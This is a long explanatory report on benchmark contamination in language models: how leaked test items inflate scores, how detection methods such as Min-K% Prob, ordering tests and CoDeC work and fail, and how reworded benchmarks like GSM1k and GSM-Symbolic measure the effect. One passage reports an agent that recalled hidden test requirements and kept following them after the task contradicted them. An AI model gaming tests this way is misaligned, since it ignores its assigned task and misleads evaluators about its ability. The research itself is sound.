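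When test items leak into post-training data, the model gets little further training in which it could forget them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions. The version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks, while the version trained on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of all six tests averaged 53.3%. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%. Fewer than 4,000 leaked examples therefore produced more than half the gain that came from using 80 times as much clean data. But the model still failed nearly half the items after seeing each one three times, so *m* can be far below 100% even for items that are certainly in the data.

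### When unseen items improve too

The score identity treats *g*, the accuracy on unseen items, as a fixed measure of what the model can do. This was roughly right in the pretraining experiments. The models in *Hubble* mostly did no better on unseen items of a leaked test, and they did worse on one test, WinoGrande.

The fine-tuning experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues did not follow this pattern. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small, specialised dataset.) In the experiment on MuSR's stories, described earlier, fine-tuning on exact duplicates raised Olmo 3's accuracy from 66.0% to 87.9% on the duplicated half and to 87.3% on the other. The usual check for contamination compares the score on the whole test with the score on its clean half. Here it would show an inflation of only 0.3 points, even with a perfect filter. The leak had actually raised the score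 by about 21.6 points, and the check missed almost all of this increase because *g* had risen along with *m*.

Training on reworded or regenerated MuSR stories raised the score as much as training on exact duplicates. Text that resembled MuSR items without duplicating them made almost no difference.

Results on the other two tests were less dramatic. Training on exact duplicates of half the ZebraLogic puzzles raised accuracy by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 points on the "unseen" half, though many of the unseen puzzles were already in Olmo 3's earlier training data. Altered versions of the puzzles barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, semantic duplicates added 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half, whereas exact duplicates helped almost only on the seen half. This may be because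 varied examples push a model to learn a method, while identical ones let it memorise the answers.

These experiments used a very concentrated dose. The researchers therefore ran another in which each of 125 MuSR items had four duplicates among 10,000 training examples, a rate they had estimated from the MBPP duplicates in Olmo 3's data. After ten passes through the examples, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had all gained on the unseen items:

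| Model | Gain on seen items | Gain on unseen items |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The gains are relative to a model trained only on clean examples. For Olmo 3, part of the gap on unseen items arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

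Spiesberger and colleagues call this amount of duplication realistic, but it is probably high for MuSR, since they found no duplicates of MuSR items in Olmo 3's data. With four duplicates of each of 125 items, MuSR stories made up 5% of the training examples, and the model was trained on each story ten times. The result is better evidence that a modest number of disguised duplicates can raise a score than that the typical gain is 10 points.

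The duplicates also included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Reasoning from a better teacher model produced larger gains, so the smaller model may have learned Claude's approach to such stories as well as their contents. Because MuSR's makers generated the stories from a common recipe, an approach that works on one is likely to work on the next. The smaller model would have learned much less from a leak of only the correct answer letters.

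### Why rewording sometimes makes no difference

Singh (2026) shows in *LeakScale* that a model that has memorised a test can keep its advantage when someone rewords the questions, although Schaeffer's small models lost theirs. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with a value missing. A task might select the records above some threshold and offer 3, 5, 7 and 9 as possible thresholds. The correct one depended on an invented registry that linked a value to a code printed in the task. However well a model could program, it had only a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly if it had not seen the registry.

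Half of the tasks were in SQL, a language for querying databases, and half were in Python. Singh fine-tuned four versions each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, two for each language. The two versions were trained on the registry entries for opposite halves of that language's tasks, with each entry appearing 32 times in each of two formats. Each model therefore had, for every task, one version trained on the entry and one that wasn't, which rules out the possibility that the leaked tasks were easier.

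| Model and language | Entry not seen | Entry seen | Gain | Gain after rewording | Gain after renaming the data fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 points | 3.2 points | 3.3 points |
| Mistral, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 points | 7.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 points | 10.3 points | 5.6 points |
| Gemma, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 points | 4.1 points | 4.5 points |

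Rewording a task hardly reduced the gain, and renaming its data fields clearly reduced it in only two of the four cases. This is because the leaked material had taught the model to associate a code with a value, and the code was still there after the rewording. In Schaeffer's experiment, the models had instead memorised passages of text. Rewording removed the cue that made them recite the text, and changing the numbers made the memorised answer wrong.

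*Hubble* contains a similar contrast. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of invented biographies, and the models could then answer questions about the people in them, but training on paraphrases of exam questions from the MMLU benchmark did not help models answer the originals. Format also mattered. When models were trained on WinoGrande questions in multiple-choice form and tested on them in fill-in-the-blank form, accuracy fell as the number of copies in the training data rose.

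A score that stays high when the questions are reworded may therefore reflect a real skill, a method that works only on one test, or a leaked fact. LeakScale's tasks are an extreme case because they depend on an arbitrary code, which most benchmark questions do not. But many trivia and science questions depend on a single fact, and a model that learned the fact from a leaked test will still know it however the question is phrased. It is not obvious that this is a problem, since a person who learns a fact from an old exam paper also knows it afterwards.

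Singh warns that the study does not estimate how much contamination on the web affects scores. Its gains are also hard to generalize to other settings. The models were right at most 36% of the time after 64 exposures to an entry, perhaps partly because Singh applied the fine-tuning at reduced strength. Singh also trained each version only once, so the margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

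### What this implies for frontier models

Only the companies behind the strongest models could run these experiments at full scale. The largest controlled pretraining run covered here trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, while a current model is trained on tens of trillions. So the direction of most effects is fairly clear, but their size is not.

A test that appeared once or twice early in pretraining has probably had little direct effect on a frontier model's score, but the model may not have forgotten every test it was trained on. Bordt and colleagues saw complete forgetting when models were trained on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters recommends. Small models are often trained this way, but Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 37 per parameter, which is less than twice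 the recommended ratio. From its likely weight-decay settings, Bordt and colleagues estimated that it had forgotten roughly the first 10% of its training data. They expect real forgetting to be faster than such estimates, but much of the remaining data could still have influenced the finished model. Copies of a popular test are also scattered across the web, so a model may be trained on them repeatedly, including late in training.

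Leaks late in training are a more serious concern, because post-training relies on the kind of checkable problems that benchmarks contain. In the experiments on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, these leaks raised scores by roughly 10 to 20 points on several tests. A large company's post-training data is much more varied, which would dilute any one test, but its models are also much better at picking up a pattern from a few examples. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

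Recall at this stage can even lead a model to follow the test it remembers instead of the task it was given. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites recent audits of an agent that stated hidden test requirements in 23% of its attempts, which its predecessor had never done. The agent kept following those requirements after the auditors changed the task to contradict them.

The same paper proposes an "Anti-Hack score", which counts every leaked item as wrong. This would lower the 70.5% in the example at the start of this section to 42%, well below the 60% that the model would get on a fresh test. The adjusted score can be read as a floor, because it assumes that the model would have failed every item it had seen. For ERNIE-5.5-Flash on HumanEval the floor is under 4%, so the published score could reflect almost any level of programming ability. The floor also assumes that the leaked items have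 been found and that *g* has not risen, though *g* did rise on MuSR.

Moderate inflation matters more for ranking models than for judging whether a model is any good. Ten extra points could easily put a model ahead of a rival that is really three points better, but they would not turn a useless model into one that scores 90%. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against taking their results as proof that recent progress is an illusion, and the size of the measured effects supports them. Scores on some hard tests have risen from a few per cent to nearly 100%. A leak could produce such a rise only if the model had seen most of the test, or had learned from part of it a method that solved the rest.

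Developers could measure much of this instead of guessing. Singh suggests that benchmark makers keep private variants of their tests and use them to measure how much exposure changes a score. A company could measure this effect in a real training run by adding a few hundred newly written questions to the training data, each a known number of times, holding back a matching set, and publishing the difference in scores between the two sets.

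## How can outsiders tell whether a model has seen a test?

Most companies keep their training data private, so outsiders have to look for traces of a test in how a model behaves. Anyone who can use a model can read its answers, but many methods also need the probability the model assigns to each token of a given text. Testers can compute these probabilities for any model whose weights are public, but companies that run closed models often provide few or none of them.

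### Finishing a cut-off question

The simplest method is to show the model the first part of a test question and let it write the rest. If it reproduces the rest word for word, it has probably trained on the question. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, asks how many integers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model wrote out the rest of the problem exactly, worked through it and gave the right answer, 7. Given the same words, Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, made up a different problem.

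The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly, depending on how much of the problem it received:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 40% | Given 60% | Given 80% | Llama 3.1 8B, given 60% | Given 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 39.2% | 54.6% | 65.8% | 3.8% | 17.8% |
| AMC | 36.1% | 42.2% | 55.4% | 0% | 4.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 20.0% | 56.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
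| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |

The last two tests came out after Qwen2.5, so they measure how often the model can guess the end of a problem that was not in its training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, it never guessed the rest. Its exact completions of more than half of the MATH-500 problems are therefore very strong evidence of memorisation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly from the first 60% of the question, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

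False alarms arise mainly because some endings are easy to guess. When given the first 80% of a problem, both models completed a few of the new problems exactly. Testers therefore need to cut the question off early and run the same check on questions the model cannot have seen.

The method also misses leaked questions that the model can't recite, and a chatbot given half a question may ask for the other half instead of completing it.

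A variant for multiple-choice tests hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to supply it. The hidden option is a wrong one because the model could work out the right one. For example, a question might ask which town lies on the Danube and offer Ulm, Kassel, Erfurt and a hidden fourth option. Knowing geography doesn't help much, because hundreds of towns are not on the Danube. A model that repeatedly supplies the exact missing option across many questions has probably trained on the test. This variant also needs only the model's answers. It gives false alarms when the options form an obvious set, such as the four seasons, and it misses leaks that contained the question and answer but not the other options.

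### Suspiciously predictable text

A model should assign unusually high probability to text it has trained on. This can be measured by the average log probability of the tokens, but a high average doesn't prove that the model has seen the text, because some sentences are predictable to any model when they are short, simple or full of stock phrases.

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a measure called Min-K% Prob, which uses only the least predictable tokens. Text that is new to a model usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, such as an odd name or number. If the model has trained on the text, even those words should be less of a surprise. For a text *x*, let *S* be the *k*% of its tokens with the lowest probabilities. The score is

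Min-K%(*x*) = (1 / |*S*|) · Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁), summed over the tokens in *S*

If a question has 40 tokens and *k* is 20, the score is the average log probability of the eight least probable tokens. The score is −6.9 if the model gives each of those a probability of 0.001, and −3.0 if it gives each 0.05. The second score is closer to what a tester would expect from a memorised question. *Gap-K%* (2026) describes a successor, Min-K%++, which first normalises the log probabilities so that a token does not count as surprising merely because many different words could have come next.

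The tester still has to decide which scores are high enough to be suspicious, and that requires comparing them with scores on similar text that the model has not trained on. If the unseen text is newer or harder, the scores may differ for that reason alone.

Researchers usually report how well such a method works as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), likelihood methods perform near chance when the seen and unseen texts are otherwise alike. Access to the model's internal workings may not help much either. The same paper cites a method that used a model's internal activations and reached an AUC of only 54.0% for texts the model had trained on once and 51.9% for texts it had trained on twice.

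### The order of the questions

The order of questions in a benchmark file is often arbitrary. When it is, a model that never trained on the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) uses this to build a statistical test for whether a model has trained on a benchmark.

The tester joins the questions into one long text in their published order and computes its log probability. The tester then shuffles the questions *m* times and computes the log probability of each shuffled version. If *r* of the shuffled versions score at least as high as the published order, then

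*p* = (*r* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

If the model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to any of 99 shuffled versions, *p* is 0.01. A model with no preference for the published order would produce this result 1% of the time. With *m* shuffles, the *p*-value can't fall below 1/(*m* + 1), and each shuffle requires another pass over the whole benchmark, so strong evidence takes a lot of computation. Oren and colleagues reduce the computation by splitting the file into shards and testing those.

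Unlike Min-K% Prob, the ordering test needs no comparison text, and the tester can choose the false-alarm rate in advance. That rate holds only if the published order is arbitrary. If the makers sorted the questions by topic or difficulty, a model might assign that order a higher probability without having trained on the file.

A positive result suggests that the model trained on a copy of the test file. ERNIE-5.5-Flash, for example, must have trained on such a copy to recite HumanEval problems in sequence. The test is likely to miss questions that reached the model one at a time through forum posts, or in a dataset that developers shuffled before training. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) applies the test to the base and post-trained versions of the same models to find out at which stage a leak occurred.

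### Whether examples help

People often put a few solved examples in a prompt because they help a model with an unfamiliar task. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose a method called CoDeC that checks whether such examples still help. For each item *x* in a dataset, the tester computes the average log probability of its tokens, then puts another item from the same dataset in front of it and computes the average again. The difference is

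Δ(*x*) = average log probability with the example − average log probability without it

CoDeC's contamination score is the percentage of items for which the example made the model less confident (a negative Δ). If a dataset is new to the model, an example reveals its style and format, so confidence usually rises. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds nothing and may disrupt its recall of the exact text. CoDeC requires token probabilities, but it needs only two passes per item, and about 100 items give a stable score.

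Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on open models with known training data, comparing datasets the models had trained on with datasets published later. CoDeC separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% Prob. But the methods only had to distinguish whole datasets, many of them very different from one another, which is much easier than distinguishing two halves of the same test.

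Training on related text also raises the CoDeC score. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on some questions from the MMLU exam, CoDeC gave high scores to MMLU questions that the model had not trained on. The researchers say that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data. They suggest reading it as a sign that a model has specialised in that kind of text, and they expect that, among models with similar accuracy, those with lower CoDeC scores will generalise better. CoDeC could therefore help find soft contamination, but it can't support an accusation that a developer trained on the test.

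### How often the detectors are right

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) compared CoDeC with two forms of dataset inference, which combines many weak likelihood signals to test whether a suspect set of texts is more familiar to the model than a set it was not trained on. The standard form needs a real unseen set of the same kind, while the "post-hoc" form uses a small language model to generate a substitute.

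Across 335 checks on 25 models, the methods gave the right answer 201 times, or 60%. Most checks used the practice questions that come with a benchmark, because developers often disclose whether they trained on those. (Training on practice questions is normally allowed.) The breakdown is more revealing than the total. The last two rows of this table show how two rules that ignore the model would have done:

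| Method | Parts of the Pile, a public text collection (16 of 32 seen) | OLMo 2 and three benchmarks (3 of 18 seen) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference, real comparison set | 28 of 32 correct | 12 of 18 correct |
| Dataset inference, generated comparison set | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 (three checks not run) |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 |
| Always answer "seen" | 16 of 32 | 3 of 18 |
| Always answer "not seen" | 16 of 32 | 15 of 18 |

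On the Pile, CoDeC labelled everything as seen, including the parts the developers had held back. On OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, CoDeC and standard dataset inference both did worse than always answering "not seen". There were too few GSM8K test questions to run post-hoc dataset inference on them, but it got 13 of the other 15 checks right, one more than always answering "not seen" would have. Standard dataset inference correctly flagged OLMo 2's training on the GSM8K practice questions, but it also flagged the practice questions of MMLU and DROP, which OLMo 2 had not trained on. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that these false positives arose because the practice and test questions in those benchmarks differ in style or difficulty. On medical models, standard dataset inference missed training on MedQA in every case.

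On the Pile, the post-hoc form failed because a sample the size of a benchmark contains too little text to train a convincing generator. When Zarzecki and colleagues reran the final stage with a generator trained on far more text, the post-hoc form got 23 of 32 right instead of 12.

The researchers used default settings, so tuning might raise these figures. They also ran the methods on small open models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. The methods flagged most of these models on at least some benchmarks, with Google's Gemma 3 the main exception. Because the same methods had wrongly flagged OLMo 2, these results are weak evidence that the models had seen the tests. Only the companies can check whether the flags are correct.

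Dataset inference worked well in the first row of the table, where the comparison set really was of the same kind. To make such comparisons possible, *Excess Separability* recommends that benchmark makers hold back a randomly chosen part of each new test as a "matched twin", which HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU lack. Any systematic difference in how a model responds to the two parts would then be hard to explain except by exposure to the published part.

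### How later training hides the signs

Reinforcement learning late in training can remove the traces that detectors rely on. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, researchers fine-tuned models on worked solutions to half the questions in six benchmarks. Simple likelihood methods then detected the leaked questions with an AUC of about 73%, and a method that also assumes access to the distribution of the training data reached 89%.

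The researchers then continued training with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that earned more than the group's average reward. After a short run on other, clean problems, all ten detection methods became less accurate, and they kept getting worse as training continued.

The leaked questions still raised the model's scores after GRPO training. Before GRPO, the contaminated version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 8.8 points more than a clean version on the six tests. After both versions had the same clean GRPO training, the contaminated one still led by 5.0 points. For a Llama model, the lead shrank from 7.4 points to 6.3.

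The researchers traced the effect to a part of the algorithm that includes clipping, a rule that limits how far a single update can move a token's probability. A simpler method, which trains the model on its own correct answers, left the signs in place until the researchers added this part to it. Many other reinforcement learning algorithms use clipping too, so developers may erase the evidence of a leak without meaning to.

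Detection also failed when the researchers leaked worked solutions to models that already reasoned well, as the last step of training. Almost every method did no better than guessing, because the models had become more confident on the unseen half of each test too, leaving little difference to detect. Spiesberger and colleagues saw the same pattern in scores, which rose equally on both halves of MuSR after training on one half.

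### What a negative result rules out

A detector that finds nothing may have examined a clean model, or it may have been too weak to find a real leak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how many questions a tester would need. Let *f* be the fraction of the benchmark that the model trained on. Let *e* be the gap between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on unseen ones. For an 80% chance of finding a leak, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of questions is roughly

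*n* ≈ ( 2.486 / (*f* · *e*) )²

If *e* is 0.5 and the model has trained on 30% of the test, the tester needs about 275 questions to detect the leak. If it has trained on 10%, the tester needs about 2,500, which is more than many benchmarks contain. With the same detector and a 500-question test, the smallest leak the tester could expect to find is about 22% of the test.

The formula is only a guide. In the researchers' own trials, it was unreliable when the number of questions it gave was small. It also requires a value for *e*, which testers can estimate only from questions they know the model has or hasn't seen. That value also depends on the kind of leak. When Shihab and colleagues planted questions in a small model, exact copies left a stronger trace than paraphrases.

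*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) compares how well AI agents find the right file to edit in benchmark tasks and in similar tasks from outside the benchmark. The agents did better on the benchmark tasks in every comparison, but the main confidence intervals all included zero, so the differences could have been due to chance. Even a clear gap would not have shown that contamination was the cause, since the two sets of tasks might differ in other ways.

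A company cannot fairly cite a negative result as proof that its model has not seen a test unless the tester also reports the smallest leak the method could have detected. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical checks cannot yet replace open records of the training data.

### Qwen2.5 and the random rewards

A positive result is evidence that the model has seen some of the test. But as Shihab and colleagues point out, a small *p*-value doesn't measure how much of the test leaked or how much the leak affected the score. The inflation of the score, *f*(*m* − *g*), depends on both the share of the test that leaked, *f*, and how much better the model does on questions it has seen, *m* − *g*.

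It can be hard to tell how much seeing a test affected a model's score, as research on Qwen2.5 shows. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, June 2025) reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, although they contain no information about which answers are right. Random rewards did little for Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

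Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping lets random updates strengthen habits the model already has. They pointed to Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code that it never runs, which tends to accompany correct answers. The frequency of this habit rose from 65% to over 90% during the training.

Wu and colleagues proposed that random rewards helped Qwen2.5 recall answers it had memorised. Clipping typically keeps a token's new probability within 20% of its old one, so a token at 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping doesn't limit its rise. Random updates therefore tend to push tokens that are already very likely towards certainty. Most tokens in a memorised solution are very likely, so these updates would make the model more likely to reproduce it.

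The training wrapped each question in a chat template, a fixed format that the base model was not used to and that lowered its starting score. Much of the gain only brought the model back to what it could do without the template.

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues needed problems that Qwen2.5 could not have memorised. They wrote a program that builds random arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. For each of two lengths, 5 and 10 steps, they trained the model on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others. Because the answers often have many decimals, the accurate reward depended on how close the model came to the correct answer. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, any gains were small and unstable, and they faded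 on the longer problems. When the researchers reversed the rewards, performance collapsed.

The experiment is consistent with memorisation but doesn't show that memorisation is the cause. Long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways besides being new, and random rewards may have failed there because the task calls for different skills. Wu and colleagues therefore go too far when they say the experiment rules out the rival explanation, that Qwen2.5 is simply good enough at mathematics to benefit from noisy training.

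*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how a model retrieves stored answers. During training with incorrect rewards, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the full text of problem and answer became less predictable. For Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and Yan and colleagues traced the retrieval mainly to layers 18 to 20. They then built a detector that flags prompts likely to trigger retrieval, and weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 whenever it flagged one. With those neurons weakened, the model again failed 19 of 128 MATH-500 problems that it had learned to solve through the training. The detector flagged no problems in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

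This is good evidence that recall contributed to the gain, but 109 of the 128 answers survived. The study also counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion. It treats two tests as contaminated, including Minerva Math, but Wu and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of that test's problems when given the first 60% of each.

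Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the roles of both clipping and memory. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved under random rewards without it. They also saw gains in QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, and in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on a stronger model's output. They argue that strong models benefit because most of their answers are right, so random rewards do less damage. However, less damage doesn't explain why the models improved. The Llama result is also weak evidence against contamination, because they report that both the base model and the teacher had shown signs of contamination on MATH-500.

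The best evidence that contamination is not the full explanation came in October 2026. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used two snapshots of OLMo 2 and newly generated arithmetic problems, so neither snapshot could have memorised the answers. One snapshot came from the end of pretraining, and the other from 5 billion tokens into the next stage, which used more selective and task-focused data. Mao and colleagues trained both snapshots on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times each. When the later snapshot had generated the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. They conclude that training with random rewards can bring out a skill that a model has but seldom uses.

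Their most striking figures need the same caution as a selected demonstration. One run raised the later snapshot's score from 13.5% to 80%, but the 16 runs in that group gained only 4.5 points on average. The second stage of OLMo 2's training may also have included many problems of the same kind, so the hidden skill could be quite narrow.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Qwen2.5 almost certainly memorised much of MATH-500, but we don't know how many of the 21.4 points came from that. Comparing Qwen with Llama can't tell us, because the two families differ in far more than their exposure to one test. A cleaner experiment would pretrain two models identically, except for including the test in one model's data, and then train both with random rewards.

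## Do scores fall when the questions are reworded or new?

Outsiders can test Qwen2.5 on new problems, even though they cannot retrain it with the MATH problems left out. If a score depends on memorized problems, it should fall on equally hard questions the model has never seen. This test needs only the model's answers, so it also works on closed models.

The trouble is that the new questions may be harder. As before, let *f* be the fraction of a test that a model has seen, and *m* and *g* its accuracy on the seen and unseen items. If it gets a share *h* of the new questions right, its score falls by

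drop = *f*(*m* − *g*) + (*g* − *h*)

The new term, *g* − *h*, is the effect of harder questions. If the model that scored 70.5% with 10.5 points of inflation got 52% on the new questions, its score would drop by 18.5 points, 8 of them because the questions were harder. A tester who sees only the two scores can't separate this effect from that of memory. Leading models' scores fell from over 70% on one coding benchmark to about 23% on its successor, and even sceptics such as Landgrebe and Smith concede that some of that gap reflects harder tasks.

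### New problems matched to old ones

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took care to keep the difficulty equal. Their company, Scale AI, paid people to write GSM1k, a new counterpart to the GSM8K school mathematics test. The writers saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps and wrote a new one that took the same number, without help from language models. Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Scale discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. After this and a further quality check, 1,375 of the original 2,108 problems were left. The researchers dropped another 170 to make the answers about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

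They also used people to test how well the two sets matched. Workers who had to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15-minute sessions, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. The new problems may therefore be slightly easier, which would hide a little of any inflation in GSM8K scores. A third check, using models older than GSM8K, is weaker evidence because one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

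These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 points |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 points |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 points |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 points |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 points |

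Scores fell on the new problems for Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's at nearly every size, while the leading models of the time scored almost as well as before. The 95% interval around GPT-4o's drop runs from about −2 to +2 points, so the test can't rule out a little inflation in its original score. Inflation could add at most 7 points to the score of a model that solves 93% of new problems.

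The size of a drop also depended on the prompt. With different worked examples and a different answer format, Llama 3 8B's drop shrank from 6.2 to 2.3 points, while the drop for an April 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5. Zhang and colleagues found the same overall pattern with both prompts, but a drop of 2 or 3 points in a single model means little because changing the prompt can shift the result by that much.

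Either the strongest models had learned enough mathematics for leaked problems not to matter, or their developers had filtered the training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflation, and it would be odd for a company to filter the data for only one model. They also stress that models with inflated scores could still do mathematics. Phi-2 scored about 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved half of them.

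Leaked questions don't seem to explain all of the drops in score. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K text tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd's score dropped a lot, although the model assigned the text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models' scores barely dropped, although their public training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also inflate a score by training on similar problems or by keeping whichever version of a model does best on GSM8K.

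GSM1k was deliberately built the same way as GSM8K, so a model that has learned only that kind of problem would do well on both. GSM1k would therefore not detect the kind of inflation seen on MuSR, where scores also rose on items the model had not trained on.

The GSM1k results date from April to July 2024. Zhang and colleagues committed to releasing the problems by June 2025 because they expected that school mathematics would by then be too easy to tell new models apart.

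### Changing the names and numbers

Altering existing questions is cheaper than writing new ones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. In one of them, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. The tube must have held 14 balls. The template keeps the story but varies the names and numbers, so another version might have 64 blocks, 37 animals, 52 rings and 293 toys, which makes 140 balls. The researchers, most of them at Apple, generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models. They also wrote versions with an extra clause that has no bearing on the answer. These are some of the results:

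| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the drops. They also proposed a stronger hypothesis, that these models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate the steps they saw in training.

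Most of the drops from new names and numbers are too small to support either conclusion. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that a score on 100 questions is imprecise. Phi-3.5-mini got 88% of the original problems right, with a 95% interval from about 82% to 94%, so its drop to 82.1% on the altered problems could be due to chance. By this standard, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the altered problems, and one did significantly better. Comparing groups of seven models instead of single ones gave weak evidence of a general decline.

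Two of those four results look like clerical errors. The published table gives Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B exactly the same scores and standard deviations on the altered problems as their chat versions, although each model scored very differently from its chat version on the original problems.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but replied that the critics had the wrong idea of reasoning. Mirzadeh's team thinks someone who really understands a school problem should solve it every time, whatever names it uses, so any variation is a bad sign. That standard seems too strict, since people who understand subtraction still make occasional mistakes.

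The critics also noticed that the altered problems use larger numbers. The toy template allows totals from 100 to 500, so it can't produce the original problem, which has 62 toys. The ICLR Blogposts critique estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in that problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference comes from arithmetic alone, and the model's total drop was 5.9 points.

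Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models. Using a method that accounts for some templates being harder than others, they found a statistically significant change in eight models, where chance alone would produce about one. Across the whole test, the numbers were larger than in the original questions, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

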